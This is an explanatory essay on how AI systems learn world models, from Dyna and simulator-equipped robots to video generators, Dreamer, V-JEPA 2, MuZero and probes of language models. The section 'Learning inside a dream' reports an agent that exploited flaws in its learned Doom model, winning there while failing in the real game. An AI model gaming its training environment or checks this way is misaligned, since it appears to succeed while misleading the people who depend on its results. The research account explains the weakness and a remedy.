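What an AI system's world model contains depends mainly on which errors its training penalises. A video generator learns how a scene should look from moment to moment, but often loses track of what happens out of view. A game-playing program may keep only what affects its score, which works well except when it has to judge a way of playing it hasn't practised. None of the world models that AI systems learn is a replica of the world, and the models that look most like the world aren't always the best for choosing actions.

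### Trying things in your head

AI researchers took up the idea of an inner test early, partly from Dennett. In 1991, the computer scientist Richard Sutton described planning as "trying things in your head", citing Craik and Dennett's *Brainstorms*. His program Dyna learns from reward, as a Skinnerian creature does, but it also keeps a table of what followed each action. After every real move, it updates the value of that move and adds the result to the table. It then picks some earlier moves at random from the table and updates their values as if it had just repeated them.

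In a maze with 47 open squares, Dyna needed about 25 trips to learn a good route without imagined moves, about five trips with five imagined moves for each real one, and about three with 50. A purely Skinnerian program, which makes no imagined moves, learns only about the last square before the goal from its first successful trip. Imagined moves carry that square's value back to earlier squares in the table without the program taking another real step.

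Dyna's table resembles the pilots' book, since it lists what follows from what and has no part that behaves like a maze. Dyna also runs most of its inner trials before it has to choose. When it reaches a junction, it only compares stored values, much like a rat that had already lowered the value of pressing a lever while resting in its cage.

Inner trials can also preserve a mistake. When experimenters opened a shortcut in a maze Dyna had already learned, the basic program never found it, because its table didn't contain the new route and every simulated move repeated an old result. To fix this, Sutton added a bonus for moves the program hadn't tried for a long time.

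### A robot with a copy of its corridor

The roboticist Alan Winfield came much closer to building a replica. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), he calls his small wheeled robot "an artificial Popperian Creature". Every half second, a simulator tries out about 30 possible actions and rules out those that would end badly. The robot's ordinary controller then chooses among the rest.

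Christian Blum, Winfield and Verena Hafner tested the design in a corridor where five other robots moved around like inattentive pedestrians. Their paper, *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018), describes a "virtual duplicate" of the surroundings, in which simulated robots run the same control code as the real ones. The researchers wrote this duplicate by hand, and a motion-capture system supplied the robot with the position of everything around it.

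Over 54 runs, a robot that relied only on its short-range sensors spent 25.2 per cent of its time within 22 centimetres of another robot, a distance counted as dangerous. With the simulator, this fell to 2.0 per cent, but the robot took about 60 per cent longer to reach the end of the corridor because it made detours.

Even this model left out robots outside a certain area and simulated only 7.5 to 15 seconds ahead. A longer simulation would have taken more computing and made the predictions less accurate. It could also have kept the robot from acting at all, since almost any action leads to a dangerous encounter if the simulation runs long enough.

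The researchers also ran the experiment entirely in simulation, so that the robot's inner copy matched the simulated corridor almost perfectly. The robot then spent only 0.3 per cent of its time in danger. The difference between 0.3 and 2.0 per cent is a rough measure of the harm done by small mismatches between a good simulator and the world.

Winfield (2007), in *Walterian Creatures*, proposed adding a floor to Dennett's tower for robots that could test changes to their own bodies in simulation and then rebuild themselves.

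### What training penalises

Blum's group wrote its model of a corridor by hand, but nobody can do that for a busy kitchen, so most current systems learn their models from recordings or from their own experience. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes models that predict the next observation, such as a video frame, from models that predict a latent state, an internal summary that the system has learned to produce. Neither kind has to capture everything. Each kind of training penalizes some mistakes heavily and others hardly at all.

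| System | What it learns to predict | What it can lose at little or no cost |
|---|---|---|
| Video generators such as Genie | The next frames | A pan boiling over behind a closed door |
| Dreamer | A small image of the scene, and the reward | An indicator light that fills one or two pixels |
| V-JEPA 2 | Abstract features of missing or future parts of a video | The exact shape of the steam |
| MuZero | Rewards, values and its own choices | The tiles, the steam and anything else that affects none of these |

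### Worlds made of video

Interactive video generators look most like replicas of the world. A user moves through a generated scene with ordinary controls, and the system generates each new frame from the earlier ones and the user's latest action. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter's *Genie 3* (2025), Google DeepMind's system generates 24 frames a second without an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene.

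These systems have quickly become better at keeping a scene consistent. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, noted that Oasis, an imitation of the game Minecraft, replaced its world with a new one whenever the player looked straight up or down. Genie 3 could keep track of things that had been out of view for about a minute. Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan got access to it in November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

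A stove in such a world can glow and make water steam even if the system contains nothing that corresponds to the stove's temperature. Kelvin's tide machine had the same limitation, because it matched the record of the tides but not the sea itself. *Programmable World Model* (2026) points out that training on pixels teaches a system to produce plausible frames but doesn't explicitly require it to maintain a lasting state of the world. If a pan is out of view, the system may have no record of whether the water in it is still heating.

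*WorldMemBench* (2026) tested this with nine video models and 260 cases. In 200 of them, people, objects and places had to stay the same. In the other 60, something had to change while it was out of view. For example, a candle should be shorter when the camera returns to it. HY-WorldPlay did best on all seven measures of keeping things the same, but it started only 31.7 per cent of the changes it should have. Some of these failures may be due to not following instructions rather than to poor memory. Either way, a system that can restore an old picture can't necessarily work out what has happened since.

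*MemoBench* (2026), which came out before Genie 4, tested whether objects reappear correctly after leaving the view. No model scored above 0.6. Some scored misleadingly well on consistency because they barely moved the camera, so hardly anything left the view. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists drifting details and object permanence, the continued existence of things out of view, among the system's limitations. The drift gets worse in longer sessions.

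One remedy is to keep the state of the world outside the video model. *Programmable World Model* proposes a small conventional program that stores and updates the facts, while the video model only draws the result. Genie 4 also relies on models outside its frame generator, using Google's Gemini models to plan sequences of events and help keep the scene coherent. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) instead trains a video model directly on tasks based on experiments in developmental psychology.

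Memory for old scenes matters more for some inner tests than for others. A robot deciding whether to step over a cable needs to predict about two seconds ahead, and a generator that keeps a room consistent for only two minutes might do that well. A robot that puts a pan of water on the stove and leaves the kitchen needs a model that continues to simulate the water heating while the pan is out of view.

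A video generator isn't a Popperian creature by itself, because it neither proposes actions nor evaluates their results. DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA has pursued goals inside Genie 3, which had no information about those goals. In a robotics demonstration with Genie 4, a Gemini model wrote a plan and Genie generated video of the robot carrying it out. The inner environment, the generator of actions and the tester can therefore be separate systems.

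### Learning inside a dream

An agent that practises in a learned model may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge monsters' fireballs in the game *Doom*, using only a model learned from recorded play. In one version, the agent survived for about 2,100 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, no better than an agent that moved at random. It had found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the model from firing.

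Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, which made its flaws harder to exploit. The agent then lasted about 900 steps in the model and about 1,100 in the game. The less random model had looked more faithful but was worse for learning, because the agent could rely on its errors. Any creature that searches hard for actions that succeed in its inner model faces this danger, because it will find actions that work only in the model along with the good ones.

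Dreamer, a well-known program that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, learns a world model. It compresses each image it sees into a latent state, then learns to predict the next latent state and the reward for each action. It must also learn to reconstruct the image from each latent state. The third version learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It learned to find a diamond in Minecraft, which takes many steps, without human examples.

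Dreamer's training resembles copying the world because it involves reconstructing images, but only to learn a good latent state. When Dreamer simulates the results of its actions, typically 15 steps ahead, it predicts a sequence of latent states without needing to generate images, so these inner trials do not resemble copying.

Reconstruction seems to help a great deal. Performance fell more when Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction task from shaping the latent states than when they stopped reward and value prediction from doing so. Rewards are often rare, whereas every image gives the program thousands of pixels to learn from.

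The weakness of training a model to reconstruct images is that every pixel counts equally, whether or not it matters to the agent's task. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a ball of four pixels makes up only 0.1 per cent of the picture. A model could lose the ball and still reproduce the image almost perfectly, although the ball may be all that matters in the game. In 2021, Amy Zhang and colleagues replaced the plain background behind simulated robots with ordinary video. An agent that kept only differences relevant to future rewards handled the video backgrounds better than agents that learned by reconstructing the whole image.

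### Predicting features instead of pixels

Joint-embedding predictors avoid this problem by never reconstructing the image. The best known is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Mido Assran and colleagues described in 2025. They hid parts of more than a million hours of video, and the system learned to predict abstract features of the hidden parts. One network learned to produce these features, which nobody had specified, while another learned to predict them.

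This method would fail if the first network gave every video the same features, because the second could then predict them perfectly without learning anything about the world. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by having the second network predict features produced by a slowly changing copy of the first. LeWorldModel, a newer system that Zhu describes, instead pushes the features of different scenes apart.

Even without such a collapse, the features may be easy to predict but useless for acting. Predictability is only a rough guide to relevance, so a system that learns to ignore the steam over a pan because its shape is unpredictable might also ignore a faulty indicator light that flickers at random, although the flicker could be a warning.

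V-JEPA 2 has enough relevant information to control a robot arm. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could predict how an arm's movements would change the features. A researcher gives it a photograph of the goal, and it looks for the actions that bring the predicted features closest to the photograph's:

chosen actions = those with the smallest distance between (predicted features) and (features of the goal)

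The robot performs the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in about 80 per cent of attempts, in laboratories that were absent from its training data. This planning is a Popperian test, and it contains no picture of the arm in its new position.

The features also contain some physics. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues showed an earlier version of V-JEPA pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible video, for example, an object might vanish behind a screen. The system's predictions were worse for the impossible video in 98 per cent of the pairs in one set of tests, while a system that predicted pixels did little better than chance. On a harder set of videos that Meta published later that year, most systems, including V-JEPA 2, were close to chance.

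*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) casts doubt on the conclusion those results seemed to support, that a system has to predict abstract features to learn physics. The study used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal activity. Probes on the internal states of three video generators could tell physically plausible videos from implausible ones at least as well as probes on dedicated feature predictors such as V-JEPA, and often better.

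Both results can be right, because Garrido and colleagues measured what a system predicted, whereas the probes measured what information it contained. A generator may contain information about whether a motion is possible but not fully use it when drawing the next frame. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) cites earlier work which found that realistic-looking videos are only slightly more likely to be physically correct, and this would also help explain that finding.

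### MuZero

MuZero's model is the furthest from a replica. The DeepMind program, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2020, learned chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules. It plans by searching possible sequences of moves, using its learned model to predict where each one leads.

*Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) explains that MuZero's model is trained to predict, from each hidden state, the next reward, the value of the position and the program's policy. The training doesn't penalise the hidden states themselves, so they need not describe the board or match the state that MuZero would form if it saw the next position. This is a form of the value equivalence that Grimm and colleagues defined.

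MuZero's model is also trained only on moves the program has actually made. Suppose a rat with a model like MuZero's is in a maze with two rooms, each with a left and a right door. In both rooms, the rat always goes left and finds food worth 5. Since the value and the choice are the same in both rooms, the model can represent them as a single state. But behind the right door, one room has food worth 10 and the other has a cat. If the model uses a single state, it will predict the same result for going right in both rooms and must be wrong about at least one.

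MuZero explores more than this rat does, but it has a similar weakness. In 2023, Jinke He and colleagues used the models learned by trained versions of MuZero to estimate how well other policies would do. The estimates became less accurate as the policies differed more from those that had produced the training data. MuZero plays well partly because its search concentrates on moves to which its current policy gives a high probability, where the model is more reliable. But this limits how much planning can improve its play, because a really new strategy leads to situations that the model predicts poorly.

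This is a serious limitation for a Popperian creature, since inner tests are most valuable for actions it has never tried. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* describes a partial remedy. Besides learning from real moves, the program simulates sequences of moves and adjusts its model and values to make them consistent with each other. One version sped up learning in several Atari games and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Other versions were useless or harmful, because a model and values can be consistent but wrong. For example, a model that predicts no reward anywhere is consistent with values of zero, even if rewards exist.

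MuZero's hidden states may still contain much about the scene. In 2024, Hung Guei and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that could also reconstruct the board or screen from the hidden state. The reconstructions became less accurate the further ahead the program looked, and they were more accurate for board games than for Atari games. The programs still played well, because searching through many possible futures compensated for some of the errors. Ordinary MuZero's hidden states may contain less about the scene, since these versions had extra training to make their states readable.

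### Othello, taxis and planets

Language models learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Zhu points out that this can also teach them about actions. If a text describes an action and then its result, predicting the next words can involve predicting consequences. If the result comes before the action, prediction can involve explaining events, and if the text describes a situation and then what somebody did, it can involve choosing actions.

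The best-known early test used the board game Othello, in which players place discs on 64 squares and turn over the discs they trap. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had trained a small language model on 20 million random games, written as lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but only about one in 10,000 of the model's predicted moves was illegal.

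Li and colleagues then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the model. Their best probe misclassified fewer than 2 per cent of the squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26 per cent in an untrained network, so the low error rate must be due mostly to what the network learned in training.

The researchers also changed the model's internal activity so that the probe would read one disc as the other colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no sequence of legal moves could have produced that board. This is much better evidence for an inner model than the probe's readings alone, because it shows that the stored information affects the model's predictions.

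In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a language model can predict well without having learned an accurate map. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan. The models nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in a hundred, a model trained on the shortest routes completed only about two-thirds of its journeys. A model trained on routes that wandered at random did far better, perhaps because it had seen many more ways to get from one street to another.

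Vafa and colleagues studied planets in 2025. They trained a model on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their positions very accurately. They then gave it some further training to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton:

force = G × (mass of the sun) × (mass of the planet) / distance²

Here G is a constant. The researchers looked for a simple formula to fit the model's predicted forces, but the formulas they found made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems.

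The model could predict orbits without Newton's law because a planet follows nearly the same ellipse on every orbit, as Johannes Kepler knew decades before Newton. The ellipse is enough to predict the planet's path until something changes the forces on it. Newton's law predicts that if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would drift away and never return. An ellipse fitted to the planet's past would still predict the old orbit.

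Such networks may still be able to learn Newton's law. In early 2026, Ziming Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to predict positions as continuous quantities, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would matter less. The networks then fitted ellipses to the orbits. When the researchers also limited them to the most recent positions, the networks developed internal quantities that corresponded to Newton's forces. A network with a long history can extend the curve, but one with only the last few positions does better by working out the planet's acceleration.

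These networks were small and learned from a single kind of data. A current commercial language model can state Newton's law of gravity and write a program that applies it, because it was trained on physics books. Like Dennett's Gregorian creatures, it benefits from what others have found out. It could therefore predict the effect of a lighter sun even if it had never inferred the law from a list of positions.

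### Reading and changing what is inside

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. A powerful enough probe might also compute the information itself. For example, a list of Othello moves determines the board, so such a probe could work out the board from the moves alone. Researchers therefore compare their results with those from a control, such as the untrained Othello network. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* used the compressed video, before the generator had processed it, as its control. Probes on that video did no better than chance, so the generator's processing must have made the information readable.

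A probe can also miss information that a model contains. Li and colleagues found that simple probes, which only add up weighted signals, did badly at identifying which squares were black or white. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that simple probes did very well at identifying which squares belonged to the player about to move. Black is that player at one move and the opponent at the next, so the first probes had been trained on the wrong categories. Information can also be spread across a pattern of many units. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) mentions a video model that represented the direction of motion this way, with no single unit for it.

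Changing the internal activity is a stronger test. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies this test to the video model VideoMAE. A concept activation vector is a direction in the network's activity that separates examples with some property from examples without it. Shifting the activity along such a direction can change whether the network classifies a video as physically plausible. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics* also cites work in which similar changes altered a learned simulator's predictions.

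Even a successful intervention may identify only a trigger for a behaviour, rather than a model of the world. A cook with an aversion to a stove's indicator light will reach for her cloth if somebody switches the light on by hand, though she has no model of how stoves work. An intervention can also push a network into a state that does not normally occur, where its behaviour tells us little about how it usually works.

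A better test, like the one with the worn-out igniter, is to change one fact and see whether all its consequences, and nothing else, change. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a benchmark, What-If World, that comes close to this. Its prompts come in pairs that differ in one physical detail, and it scores whether the outcome changes as it should and whether the rest of the scene stays the same. A system that had only memorised typical videos should do badly, because the altered detail may make the typical outcome wrong.

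### Simulation or abstraction?

Researchers disagree about how detailed a capable agent's world model needs to be. In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that predicting every detail of a video wastes effort, because most details are unpredictable and don't matter. In 2024, OpenAI described video generators as a promising path towards general simulators of the physical world. Google DeepMind considers realistic simulated worlds a key step towards AI that can do most of what people can.

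V-JEPA 2's robot arm provides perhaps the best direct evidence for abstraction. Assran and colleagues compared it with Cosmos, a video generator from the chip company Nvidia that they had adapted to the same robot data. V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each action and Cosmos took about four minutes, a difference that matters for an agent that has to act in time. With Cosmos, the robot never picked up an object and put it in the right place. V-JEPA 2's own developers ran the comparison, so it isn't neutral, and video generators have become faster since.

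Dreamer, by contrast, depends heavily on reconstructing images, and an agent can learn in a sufficiently detailed model before it acts in the real world. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned Minecraft entirely from recordings of people playing. It practised only in its own model before finding a diamond in just under 1 per cent of its attempts at the real game. That rate is low, but the task takes thousands of actions, and the agent could have learned a habit that failed in the game from a single serious error in the model.

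Video generators may also look worse than they are because their mistakes, such as a cup disappearing from a generated kitchen, are easy to see. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* notes that the usual tests of memory and consistency score finished video, and that there are no equivalent tests for systems with only latent states. A feature predictor might lose track of the cup just as often without anyone noticing until a robot tried to pick it up.

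The dispute is also partly about how to train a model, not only what it should contain. A system could learn from pixels and still end up with an abstract model. Dreamer, for example, learns from images but plans without generating them. Many video generators work on a compressed version of the video, and their internal states can contain physics that the videos they produce violate.

The case for learning from pixels is strongest when nobody knows what the agent will have to do. For example, a household robot may have to fetch something from behind a red door, even if the colour of doors never mattered during its training.

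Pixels contain only what a camera can see. An electric stove may look the same hot or cold, so a video model could draw every frame correctly without keeping track of the heat, unless its training videos showed people flinching or water boiling. A program like MuZero, which draws no picture of the stove, would have to keep track of the heat if it had sometimes lost points for touching the stove.
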